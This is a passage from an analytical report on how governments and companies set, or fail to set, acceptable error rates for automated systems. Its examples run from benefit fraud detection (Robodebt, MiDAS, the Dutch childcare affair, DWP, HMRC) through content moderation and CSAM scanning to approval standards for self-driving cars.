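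The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Staff had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to seek evidence, for instance from an employer. Under Robodebt, the department asked the recipient for payslips that could be several years old and applied the average if none arrived. This saved staff time, but someone who had lost the payslips could end up with a debt.

The minister could have asked for an error rate before putting the scheme in the budget, and the head of the department could have suspended it once the mistakes became clear. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunals struck down averaging in many individual cases, but the scheme continued until 2019. The Royal Commission found averaging neither accurate nor lawful. When approving a settlement in 2021, a Federal Court judge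 said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan went further and let software issue findings of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, used fixed rules, not machine learning, to compare unemployment claims with other records, such as employers' records. When records disagreed, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, and a missing reply could lead to an automatic finding of fraud with a heavy penalty. A fault in importing data made things worse. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, the $47 million system often accused people without having all the information it needed.

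The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The state first reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). A wider review covered 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed. MIRS News Service reported the results:

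| How the agency reached the finding | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The precision of the computer-only findings was therefore about 15%. Even when investigators were involved, the state reversed nearly half of the findings. The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the review does not show how many mistakes the investigators prevented. Some people cleared of fraud may also have been overpaid through an honest error. Neither caveat justifies using a system that was wrong in most of its accusations.

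The director of Michigan's unemployment agency could have required a check of a sample of findings before any notices went out. If 85% of findings were wrong, a sample of 100 would have contained about 85 mistakes, so even a very lenient error limit would have stopped the system. The Associated Press (2017) reported that by May 2017 the state had employees making the decisions again. That August, the state said it was refunding more than $20.8 million (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

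### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch case involved machine learning, but a legal rule caused much of the damage. The Tax Administration, which paid childcare benefits, used a self-learning risk model to choose applications for manual checks. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, so the model was only one of the ways parents came under suspicion.

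A parent who could not account for part of her childcare costs might have to repay the whole benefit. If she had received €10,000 and a proportionate correction would have been €200, full repayment was 50 times as much. Under the cost rule for setting thresholds, an agency that makes its mistakes this much more harmful should require much stronger evidence before it acts. Instead, the Tax Administration wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate fraudsters, and many fell into severe debt.

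The state secretary for finance, who was responsible for the Tax Administration, could have limited both the model's use and the size of the demands. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, and Parliament could also have intervened. In 2024, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the court had approved the all-or-nothing approach for years despite knowing its "disastrous consequences". Parliament had passed the underlying laws and failed to correct them, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). The court changed course only in October 2019, in rulings covered by the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice*, the report of an earlier inquiry.

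When the government compensated parents, it chose to err in the opposite direction. It assumed that its records of letters were incomplete, so it believed parents who said they had never received one. *20000 parents wrongly compensated* (NL Times, 2026) cites sources who put the number of people paid without being entitled to compensation at about 20,000. The ministry replied that it could not draw a sound conclusion without reassessing every file. Believing parents was a defensible choice after what the state had done to them, but nobody had estimated beforehand how many errors it would cause.

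### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system with Smart Check, a machine learning model that screened applications for social assistance. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model was trained on historical data and used 15 pieces of information about each application, and an official checked the applications it flagged.

Unlike some other authorities, Amsterdam tested its model for bias before using it on real applicants. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

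Early tests showed that Smart Check unfairly flagged migrants and men. The developers reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence on the model than others. The bias then shifted to other groups, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the live pilot still showed bias against women.

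Amsterdam also compared the model with its own caseworkers, hoping to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of its investigations. The pilot did not achieve this. City officials concluded that the system was still neither fair nor effective, according to the Pulitzer Center, which supported an investigation of the project.

The city's council of benefit claimants had objected to the project because it feared discrimination. It had no veto, but its involvement made the developers explain the model to people it might flag. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the alderman in charge decided to stop the project. Elected councillors agreed at a meeting on 17 April 2024, after a technical session on the model and its results.

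This is the only case here where politicians saw measured results before a wide rollout and refused to go ahead. Wrongful investigations did not stop when the pilot ended, though. Caseworkers still chose whom to investigate, and their past choices may have been one source of the model's bias.

### Britain's model for benefit advances

DWP has used machine learning since 2022 to screen requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to new claimants waiting for their first payment. The model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who decides whether to pay without seeing the score. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), published in July 2025, is the department's first detailed fairness analysis. The table shows results for 2024–25, with the value for claimants aged 35 to 44 set to 1 for comparison.

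| Age | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| 35–44 | 1 | 1 |
| 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and was right about them less often. Claimants over 65 fared far worse, but made up only 0.1% of the data. The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and was right about equally often for both groups. The share of all requests that were wrongly referred was therefore at least twice as high for non-UK nationals.

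DWP acknowledged that the model was not working as well as expected for some groups and promised to retrain it, but kept it running because it saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination or harm. Its best evidence is that legitimate claimants whom the model referred typically waited only one extra day. The delay is a small harm for most people, but the figure covers only requests that an employee approved. DWP counts every refusal as a correct referral, so an employee who wrongly refuses an advance raises the model's measured accuracy.

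The analysis gives no overall false positive rate or precision. DWP says only that the model is about three times as effective as random selection. If 2% of requests were fraudulent, a model three times as good as chance would still be wrong about 94% of the people it referred. Outsiders cannot check the real figure because DWP withholds the scale of use from *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its entry in the government's register of algorithms. The entry names the head of the department's Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service as the official responsible for the model, which would make that person the obvious one to publish a limit.

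The model's benefits also look modest. Citing a letter to MPs, Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that it saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. DWP did not say whether that exceeded the model's cost. In August 2026 the IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry without further action after DWP assured it that nationality was not a risk factor in the model (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). That assurance does not explain the gap, since other information about a claim can be closely linked to nationality.

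In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and what share of those referrals staff had upheld. DWP answered, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. The following month IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose claims for Targeted Case Review. Both statements can be true, because a review is not formally a fraud investigation, but a wrongly selected claimant still has to deal with the review.

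### Child benefit and the missing check

A much simpler system, which matched data without machine learning, did more visible harm. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped child benefit for thousands of families because travel records suggested they had moved abroad. Some families had booked flights and never taken them. Others had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through Dublin, so the records showed no return.

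HMRC knew that the travel data were unreliable. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked whether the claimant was still working in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC could not get enough experienced staff for the full rollout, so it used temporary workers. It judged the employment check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. Families therefore lost their payments and had to prove afterwards that they lived in Britain. Many received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

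HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries before it paused the scheme. The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of the cases investigated were ineligible, down from 54% in the pilot. HMRC attributes the fall to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone. Counts of the families wrongly affected differ. The audit office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* reports that over 8,000 eligible claimants lost payments without warning. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* gives about 13,700.

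Nobody at HMRC decided that this many mistakes were acceptable. Operational staff dropped the check without formally assessing the risk, and no single senior official was responsible for the scheme. The auditors told HMRC to state how much risk it is willing to accept in such exercises, which comes close to asking for an acceptable error rate. By April 2026 HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, an average of about £63, while it estimated its savings from the rollout at £60 million.

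### Bank data and frozen accounts

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets DWP require banks to help check whether claimants are eligible. For example, a bank might flag an account holding more than a benefit's savings limit. This simple rule can be wrong when the money belongs to someone else or does not count towards the limit. Even a low error rate would affect many people. If banks checked ten million accounts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of them, DWP would receive 50,000 false leads.

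The Big Issue reports that campaigners also object to a power to take money directly from claimants' accounts. The government replies that a human always makes the final decision, but the Michigan review raises the question of how often that human would be right.

Banks also freeze accounts to protect themselves. Since October 2024, British payment firms have generally had to reimburse customers tricked into sending money to a fraudster, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost. Staff who fail to report suspected money laundering can face prosecution, and the law may prevent them from telling a customer why an account is frozen. A customer whose account is frozen by mistake may be unable to pay the rent or find out what the bank suspects.

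These rules make missed fraud expensive for the bank, while the customer bears most of the cost of a wrongful freeze. Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank £5,000, and a wrongful freeze costs it £50 in staff time and the customer £500 in missed bills. If the bank counts only its own costs, it should freeze an account when the chance of fraud is above about 1%. Including the customer's losses raises that threshold to about 10%. The reimbursement rule is good for fraud victims, but the regulator that introduced it set no matching limit on wrongful freezes.

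### The cost of missed fraud

Agencies reply that missed fraud harms the public too. DWP overpaid an estimated £9.9 billion in 2025–26, or 3.2% of its benefit spending, according to a letter summarised in the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). That money could have gone to people who needed it. Missed errors can also hurt claimants, because an innocent overpayment that continues for years may become a debt they cannot repay.

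Checking everyone equally would not necessarily be kinder. DWP used to make all new claimants attend an appointment before it paid an advance. It argues that targeting spares most honest people this trouble, and HMRC makes the same case against asking every family to reconfirm its claim. This is a good argument for targeting, provided the model or match selects better than chance. But it doesn't settle how many honest people an agency may put through a suspension, or for how long.

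Not all of the £9.9 billion is fraud. In the previous year, when DWP overpaid £9.5 billion, it attributed £6.5 billion to fraud, £1.9 billion to claimants' mistakes and £1.0 billion to official error. Under a savings target, a pound recovered counts the same whatever caused the overpayment, and the agency gets no credit for leaving a correct claim alone.

Agencies can make mistakes less harmful as well as less frequent. When HMRC restarted its travel checks in March 2026, it brought back the employment check and at first opened no more than 50 cases a week, so that staff could catch problems early. It also gave families, including those it had flagged by mistake, a month to answer its letter before it stopped any payment.

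## Content moderation: a rate chosen by the platform

A social media company has more freedom than a benefits agency, which has to explain its mistakes to ministers and auditors. The company writes the rules on what people may post, chooses the software that enforces them and decides how high the software's confidence score must be before it removes something.

### From a score to a removal

Large platforms check posts with classifiers, which are models trained on posts that people have labeled acceptable or unacceptable. Each classifier scores new posts for one type of harm, such as nudity or threats. The platform can set two thresholds for each type. Software removes posts that score above the upper threshold, human reviewers check posts that score between the two, and posts below the lower threshold stay up unless somebody reports them.

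Suppose a platform receives a million posts in a day and 4,000 of them are harassment. The score is the probability that a post is harassment. The table gives invented results for three settings of the upper threshold, with no human review.

| Score needed for removal | Posts removed | Removed wrongly | Harassment left up | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3,000 | 450 | 1,450 | 85% |
| 0.80 | 2,000 | 150 | 2,150 | 92.5% |
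| 0.95 | 1,000 | 30 | 3,030 | 97% |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 prevents the removal of 420 harmless posts but leaves up another 1,580 abusive ones, nearly four for each harmless post kept. Human review can improve this tradeoff. If reviewers made no mistakes, they could check the 1,000 posts that score between 0.80 and 0.95, remove the 880 abusive ones and leave up the other 120. In practice, reviewers make some mistakes and have time to read only a limited number of posts.

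The best threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose that missing a child abuse image does 10 units of harm and removing an innocent photo does 1. Software then minimizes expected harm by removing a photo once the chance that it shows abuse passes 1/11, or about 9%. If wrongly reporting the owner to the police does 40 units of harm, the threshold for a report is 40/50, or 80%. American law makes it hard to separate the two decisions. A company that becomes aware of apparent child abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to police forces around the world. The company can be fined for knowingly failing to report, but faces no matching fine for reporting an innocent person.

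### Choosing which mistakes to make

In *Governing Online Speech*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2021) writes that the major platforms once treated a disputed post mainly as a question about one speaker's rights, an approach she calls "posts-as-trumps". They now write rules that balance the speaker's interests against other people's, knowing that they will sometimes misapply those rules. Douek argues that since mistakes are certain at this scale, the question is how many are reasonable and which kind a platform should prefer to make.

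When YouTube sent many of its reviewers home during the pandemic in 2020, it could either remove only what the remaining staff had time to check or let its software remove more videos without human review. It chose the software and said publicly that it was accepting lower accuracy. YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos in the second quarter of that year, nearly twice as many as in the first, and restored about 160,000 after appeals, up from about 41,000.

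A reasonable overall error rate is little comfort to someone whose account was moderated by mistake, and Douek doesn't dismiss individual cases. She told Tech Policy Press' *The Sunday Show* that decisions about single posts are really important, but that arguing over them one at a time neglects the system that produces them. Her argument explains what platforms are choosing, but it doesn't by itself give them the authority to choose for everyone else.

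### Bystanders on both sides

Wrong removals mostly hurt users, who may lose a post, an account or a business. A wrong report can lead the police to visit someone's home. Users accepted the platform's terms, but that is weak evidence that they agreed to its error rate.

Content that moderation misses can hurt people who have never opened an account. A man may post sexual images of a former partner without her consent, or use a "nudify" app to make fake ones from her holiday photos. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed over 344,000 advertisements for such apps between November 2025 and January 2026, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Even one image can do lasting damage, and people may share pictures of child abuse for years after the abuse has ended.

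A platform normally notifies a user when it removes their post, but nobody notifies a woman when a classifier scores a fake nude image of her too low for removal, so she may not find out about it until someone she knows has seen it. In a 2024 case, a user reported a fake nude image of an Indian public figure on Instagram. Meta closed the report automatically because no one had reviewed it within 48 hours, then closed the user's appeal the same way. Meta removed the image only after the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, picked the case.

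Knowing employees at a platform helps people get threats reviewed. The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review either threat promptly. It looked into the account after she complained to employees she knew, but most people in her position have no such contacts.

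Legislators have begun to limit one type of error, the failure to remove harmful content. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms in the United States to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. It protects platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith, so a cautious company will remove images when in doubt. Here Congress, rather than the platforms, chose to favor removal, which may well be the right choice for this type of harm.

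### Meta's higher threshold

Meta has been unusually open about changing the balance of errors in its moderation. In late 2024, its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote, "Our error rates are too high," in a statement quoted in Northeastern University's *Meta says it's moderating too harshly*. The company estimated that one or two of every 10 removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. The estimate excluded action against large-scale spam, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

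In January 2025 Meta announced that its software would need much higher confidence before removing a post. The software would search mainly for illegal and severe violations, and Meta would rely more on users' reports for lesser ones. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, described this as a trade-off in which "we're going to catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts and accounts.

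By mid-2025 Meta had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). The number of mistakes can fall without any improvement in accuracy. If a platform wrongly removes 160 posts out of 1,000 removals, and later 40 out of 250, it has cut its mistakes by 75%, but 16% of its removals are still wrong.

The precision figures have improved less. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put worldwide precision for that quarter at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, at or near the better end of the range Meta had estimated for December 2024. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so Instagram has improved more.

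Meta also says it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post. That share is small because it is measured against hundreds of billions of posts, photos and comments. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives Meta's counts for the third quarter of 2025 as over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Together, that is about 570,000 a day.

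Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label a sample of removed posts as violating or not, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties. The reviewers apply Meta's own rules, and the company publishes one average for each platform. That average can hide a high error rate in one category. If 1% of removals were for child exploitation and half of those were wrong, while 92% of the other removals were right, overall precision would still be about 91.6%.

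Meta reports missed content as prevalence, its estimate of the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06% to 0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in early 2025. Meta attributed the rise partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. By the second quarter of 2026, prevalence was 0.20% to 0.21%, about three times its level at the end of 2024, before the policy changes.

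The higher threshold cannot be blamed for the whole increase. Meta attributes the latest rise to world events, and in 2025 it changed how reviewers label the samples. Prevalence remained steady for most other types of harm. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% after Meta used large language models to find posts its older systems had missed.

Prevalence also counts views, which do not always track harm. A threat that only its target reads adds little to the count. The measure also excludes posts that the platform has decided to allow. Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct at the same time as it raised its thresholds. It removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Those totals do not show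 how much of the drop came from avoided mistakes, from abuse that Meta now misses or from posts it now permits. The digital rights group SMEX argues that the rule changes make the apparent stability misleading. The EFF, an American civil liberties group, welcomed the effort to make fewer mistakes but objected that Meta had loosened its rules selectively, particularly for anti-LGBTQ+ speech.

Independent evidence is limited because outsiders cannot draw a random sample of what Meta removes or leaves up. In 2025 the campaign groups UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out surveyed about 7,000 users, and one in six reported suffering gender-based or sexual violence on Meta's platforms. The respondents chose to take part and there was no earlier survey for comparison, so the result shows the harm is real but not that the new threshold increased it.

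### The account bans of 2025

While Meta was reporting fewer mistakes, many people complained that it had wrongly banned them. In mid-2025, Facebook and Instagram users described losing their accounts over alleged child sexual exploitation. Meta banned one public relations professional who had posted nothing for weeks, and it cited no content as the reason, according to *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (2026). Meta admitted that a technical error had affected some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem.

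In 2026, the Oversight Board took its first case about an account ban, involving the threatened journalist. It agreed with the ban, and it received more than 750 public comments on the case, many from people who had lost their own accounts. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* quotes the Board's summary, in which users said they could not appeal or never received an explanation, and that no human seemed to have been involved. One commenter in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* wrote that people use their Facebook account to log in to other services, so a ban can lock them out of those too.

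Comments from aggrieved users cannot show how often Meta bans accounts wrongly, and some of those users may have deserved their bans. Meta's precision figures cannot show this either, because they measure decisions about pieces of content and include no separate rate for bans. The Board asked for detailed reports on account bans and suggested long but temporary suspensions for some serious violations. A temporary suspension would also do less harm than a permanent ban when Meta is wrong.

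### Apple's one-in-a-trillion target

Most companies start with hash matching to find child abuse images. Software turns a photo into a short code, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that experts have already confirmed as abuse. This method can only find known images. To find new ones, a company needs a classifier that judges what a picture shows, which is much harder.

In August 2021 Apple announced a hash-matching system for photos that customers upload to iCloud. Unusually, Apple stated an error rate per person. The chance of wrongly flagging an account would be one in a trillion, according to AppleInsider's *What you need to know*. Apple planned to reach that rate by requiring several matches before it looked at an account.

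Apple had found three false matches in a test on 100 million innocent photos, and for safety assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. On that assumption, someone with 100,000 photos should expect 0.1 false matches. If a single match were enough, about 10% of such customers would be wrongly flagged. If false matches are independent, the chance of at least k of them is roughly

0.1^k × e^(−0.1) / k!

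For k = 7 that is about 18 in a trillion, and for k = 8 about 0.2 in a trillion, so eight matches would meet the target for this customer. Apple chose 30 after assuming that every customer's library was larger than the largest one in existence, and promised never to go below the number that the target required, according to *Apple to tune CSAM system*. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, after 30 matches a second, independent hash would check the images, and then an employee would look at low-quality copies.

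The weak point is the assumption that false matches occur independently. A parent who takes 40 nearly identical pictures of a child in the bath may get 40 false matches or none. An attacker could also send someone harmless pictures altered to produce a match, and within weeks of the announcement researchers had made different images with the same hash. The second hash was meant to stop such attacks. According to OSNews' *One Bad Apple*, the image analyst Neal Krawetz rejected the one-in-a-trillion figure altogether and complained that Apple had not published enough for anyone to confirm how the system worked.

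The target also meant that Apple's system would not have flagged someone with 29 known abuse images. The children in those images had no say in where Apple set the limit.

Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. It later said that scanning private photos would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands for wider surveillance. The best-specified error rate in this field never went into use, for reasons that had little to do with the rate. In 2024 abuse survivors sued Apple for abandoning the system, arguing that the decision had left pictures of them in circulation.

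### A medical photograph

In February 2021, a nurse asked a father in San Francisco, whom the *New York Times* identified only as Mark, for photos of his toddler's swollen groin before a video appointment. Mark's phone copied the photos to his Google account, and Google's classifier flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him. Apple's design would not have flagged the photos, because they were new and matched nothing in a database.

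The San Francisco police obtained his searches, messages and location history and concluded that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account. He lost years of email and family photos. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company.

Google has people review such flags, but a reviewer who sees only the picture doesn't know about the nurse's request, which was the most important fact. The police knew about the request and cleared him, but Google did not change its decision afterward.

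Nobody knows how many others there are like Mark, but German police figures give some idea of how many reports do not involve a crime. In 2024 the Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports through NCMEC and judged 99,375 of them, or 48.3%, not to be criminal under German law. That percentage is not the error rate of the companies' software, because a picture may break American law or a company's rules but be legal in Germany, and a report may contain too little information to establish an offence. Still, anyone named in those 99,375 reports came to the attention of the police over something the police did not regard as a crime.

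Wrong reports can also harm abused children by taking investigators' time away from real cases. Meta's services sent NCMEC over 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025. If 1% were mistaken, that would be over 26,000 wrong reports. Meta has told US Senator Chuck Grassley that in many countries reports can arrive faster than the police can assess them.

### The European rules on scanning

European privacy law generally forbids companies to scan private messages, so they need an exemption to look for child abuse. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the existing exemption, according to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern about the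 effect on investigations. The exemption lapsed on 3 April, and in July the EU adopted a new one that runs until 3 April 2028.

Companies can choose whether to use the exemption, which excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, those only the sender and recipient can read. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that scan. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) requires them to limit their technology's errors "to the maximum extent possible" and to publish the numbers and rates of false positives. A person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. The regulation sets no maximum error rate, so each company decides in practice how many errors are unavoidable.

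The EU is also negotiating permanent rules. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, with prior approval, reportedly from a judge. The choice affects errors because a classifier looking for new images has to make the kind of judgement that went wrong in Mark's case. If it wrongly flagged one innocent picture in 10,000, it would flag 100,000 in every billion innocent pictures.

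Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, but Reuter reports that a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, would remove their explicit protection. The next negotiating session is due on 8 December 2026. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the plan, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning. In *Chat control evaluation report*, he quotes the European Commission's 2025 evaluation of voluntary scanning, which found that the "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate. Legislators are therefore deciding how much scanning to allow without knowing how often it makes errors.

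### Publishing error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a general duty to disclose how often moderation software makes mistakes. Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and "possible rate of error" of their automated tools, and the largest platforms must break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) explains that the official reporting templates go further by requiring accuracy, precision and recall figures for automatically removed content, and an account of how they were calculated.

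Recall is the share of all violating posts that a system catches. In the harassment example, a threshold of 0.80 gives 92.5% precision, but recall is only 46% because the software catches 1,850 of the 4,000 abusive posts. To measure recall, a platform has to search for abuse among the posts it left up. The template's wording is confusing on this point, since the posts that software has already removed include no missed violations. Accuracy is even less informative when violations are this rare.

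A platform can also change its reported error rate by changing what it counts as a mistake. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Of the 100 users wrongly affected, 20 appeal and 15 succeed. If the platform counts only successful appeals, its error rate is 1.5%. If it checks a random sample of removals, it should find a rate of about 10%. Small samples are another problem, especially in languages with few users. If a platform checks 300 removals in Maltese and finds no mistakes, it can conclude only that the error rate there is probably below 1%.

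The first reports using the new templates cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports of the eight largest social media platforms with 630 million records of individual moderation decisions that the platforms had sent to a public EU database. Every platform had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some platforms' reports conflicted with their database records. X submitted almost no records for the first 56 days, and its median delay was 30.9 days. Earlier studies had found that Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation, but their database entries described decisions that were not fully automated. Outsiders can't be sure which decisions a platform's published error rate covers if its own records conflict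 about which ones were fully automated.

Better data would make the rates easier to compare, but Article 15 requires platforms to disclose only the rate they achieved, not their target. A platform whose precision fell from 95% to 80% from one year to the next would still comply if it reported both figures correctly.

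## Autonomous driving: the human driver as the legal standard

A platform can change its moderation threshold on its own, but a company usually needs a government's permission to carry passengers in driverless cars. Someone then has to decide how often the cars may injure or kill people. Most laws describe this limit in words, often by comparing the car with a human driver.

| Place | Who decides before launch | Required level of safety | Figure |
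|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | The transport secretary | At least that of careful and competent human drivers | None |
| European Union | A national approval authority | No unreasonable risk compared with similar transport | 1 death per 10 million hours, as a guide |
| Countries applying the 2026 UN regulation | A national approval authority | At least that of a competent and careful human driver | None |
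| United States (federal law) | The manufacturer | Compliance with equipment standards | None for driving |
| California | Two state agencies | No unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury | None |

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether a vehicle may drive itself on British roads. It must travel "to an acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The minister judges this with the help of a Statement of Safety Principles. Under the Act, the Statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer than they would be without these vehicles.

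The statement is still a draft. The Department for Transport published it for consultation in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation ran until 9 September, and the government plans to put a final version before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

The draft sets the standard at a level "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers, the lowest the Act permits. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier consulted on three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Respondents agreed only that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed. The department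 now argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that demanding one would delay cars that could save lives.

*Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* points out that the phrase "careful and competent" comes from the law on human drivers. A British motorist commits careless driving by falling below the standard of a competent and careful driver. A court applies that test to one person's conduct after hearing what happened, whereas the minister has to apply it in advance to millions of journeys. No court has needed to work out how many people careful and competent drivers kill per billion miles, so the phrase does not specify a rate.

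The department considered adding a rate, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It decided against this because Britain has too few driverless cars to produce enough data, police collision records are unreliable in some areas, and crash figures arrive only after authorisation. These are good reasons not to make authorisation depend on a number. The draft also sets no figure for the minister's annual review of the fleet, where these reasons are weaker because a large fleet would by then have produced the data.

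The draft lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and taking care around pedestrians. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. Examiners can test behaviour before launch, and members of the public at workshops held for the department also described good driving in terms of behaviour. But a car can follow a sensible rule and still hurt someone because it has misinterpreted the situation.

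### Europe's figure and the UN regulation

The European Union comes closest to stating a number. Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, leaves manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for cars, lorries, buses and coaches in the EU. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

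At that rate, 10,000 vehicles each driving 12 hours a day would kill about four people a year. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles met the limit, a manufacturer would need about 30 million driving hours without a death. A test fleet of 100 vehicles driving 12 hours a day would take 68 years to do this. A fleet of 10,000 could do it in about eight months, but it would already be on the road, and if its true rate were exactly at the limit, an average of about three people would die during the test.

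Measuring risk by the hour is also more lenient towards slow traffic, including on the city streets where cars meet the most pedestrians. A limit of 10^-7 deaths per hour allows one death per billion kilometres at an average speed of 100 km/h, but four at 25 km/h.

The United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving in June 2026, according to the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs. The British consultation expected it to take effect in early 2027. The regulation's general standard is again a competent and careful human driver. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. They must run an audited safety management system and keep reporting on performance after launch.

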